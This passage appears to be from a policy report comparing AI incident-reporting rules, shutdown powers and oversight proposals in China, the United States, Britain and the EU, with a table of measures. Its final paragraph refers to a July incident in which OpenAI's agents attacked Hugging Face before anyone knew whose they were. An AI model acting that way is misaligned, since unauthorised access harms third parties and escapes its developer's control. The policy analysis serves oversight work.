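China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 covers several of the behaviours on the Institute's list, but it is guidance, so it creates no duty to report by itself. China's national emergency plan, which the State Council revised in 2025, mentions AI safety among the risks that officials should monitor. The general cybersecurity rules set the strictest deadlines. Since November 2025, they have required most network operators to report a relatively serious incident within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to do so within one hour. These requirements depend on the damage to a network, so an operator doesn't have to decide first whether a person or an AI agent caused it.

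The United States has no comparable federal duty specific to AI. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that companies have begun to adopt President Trump's safety framework, which relies on self-regulation. The bills in Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act would classify loss of control as a critical safety incident even if no one is injured, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the Department of Energy test for it, and the AI Kill Switch Act would let the government order a shutdown.

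Britain wants an international agreement first. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Almost any government could endorse human control while the phrase remains undefined. Commitments on disclosure and independent checks would be more demanding, because other countries could see whether a government was keeping them.

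| Measure | Status | Which failure it mainly helps against |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports in California | Binding | Both, but mostly after somebody has been hurt |
| Incident reports in New York | Binding from January 2027 | Both, with the same limitation |
| EU serious incident reports | Binding, though lawyers dispute their reach | Both |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign | Both |
| China's AI framework | Guidance | Both |
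| China's cybersecurity reporting rules | Binding | Security failures, including those that AI agents cause |
| President Trump's safety framework | Voluntary | Depends on what companies adopt |
| Limits on context, affordances and permissions | Voluntary | Both |
| Emergency plans of the kind RAND proposes | Voluntary | Loss of control, with much that is useful in any cyberattack |
| Independent root-cause investigations | Voluntary | Loss of control |
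| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Both |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill and AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | Loss of control |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed | Loss of control |

A government power to order a shutdown addresses the worst case, in which a developer can't or won't stop its own system. It would have made little difference in July, since OpenAI was willing to stop the agents once it understood what they were doing. Officials could not have ordered a shutdown before 20 July, because until then neither they nor OpenAI knew whose agents were attacking Hugging Face. For the power to help in a similar case, developers would also need to have a duty to report unauthorised access inside their own systems, before anyone outside is harmed.
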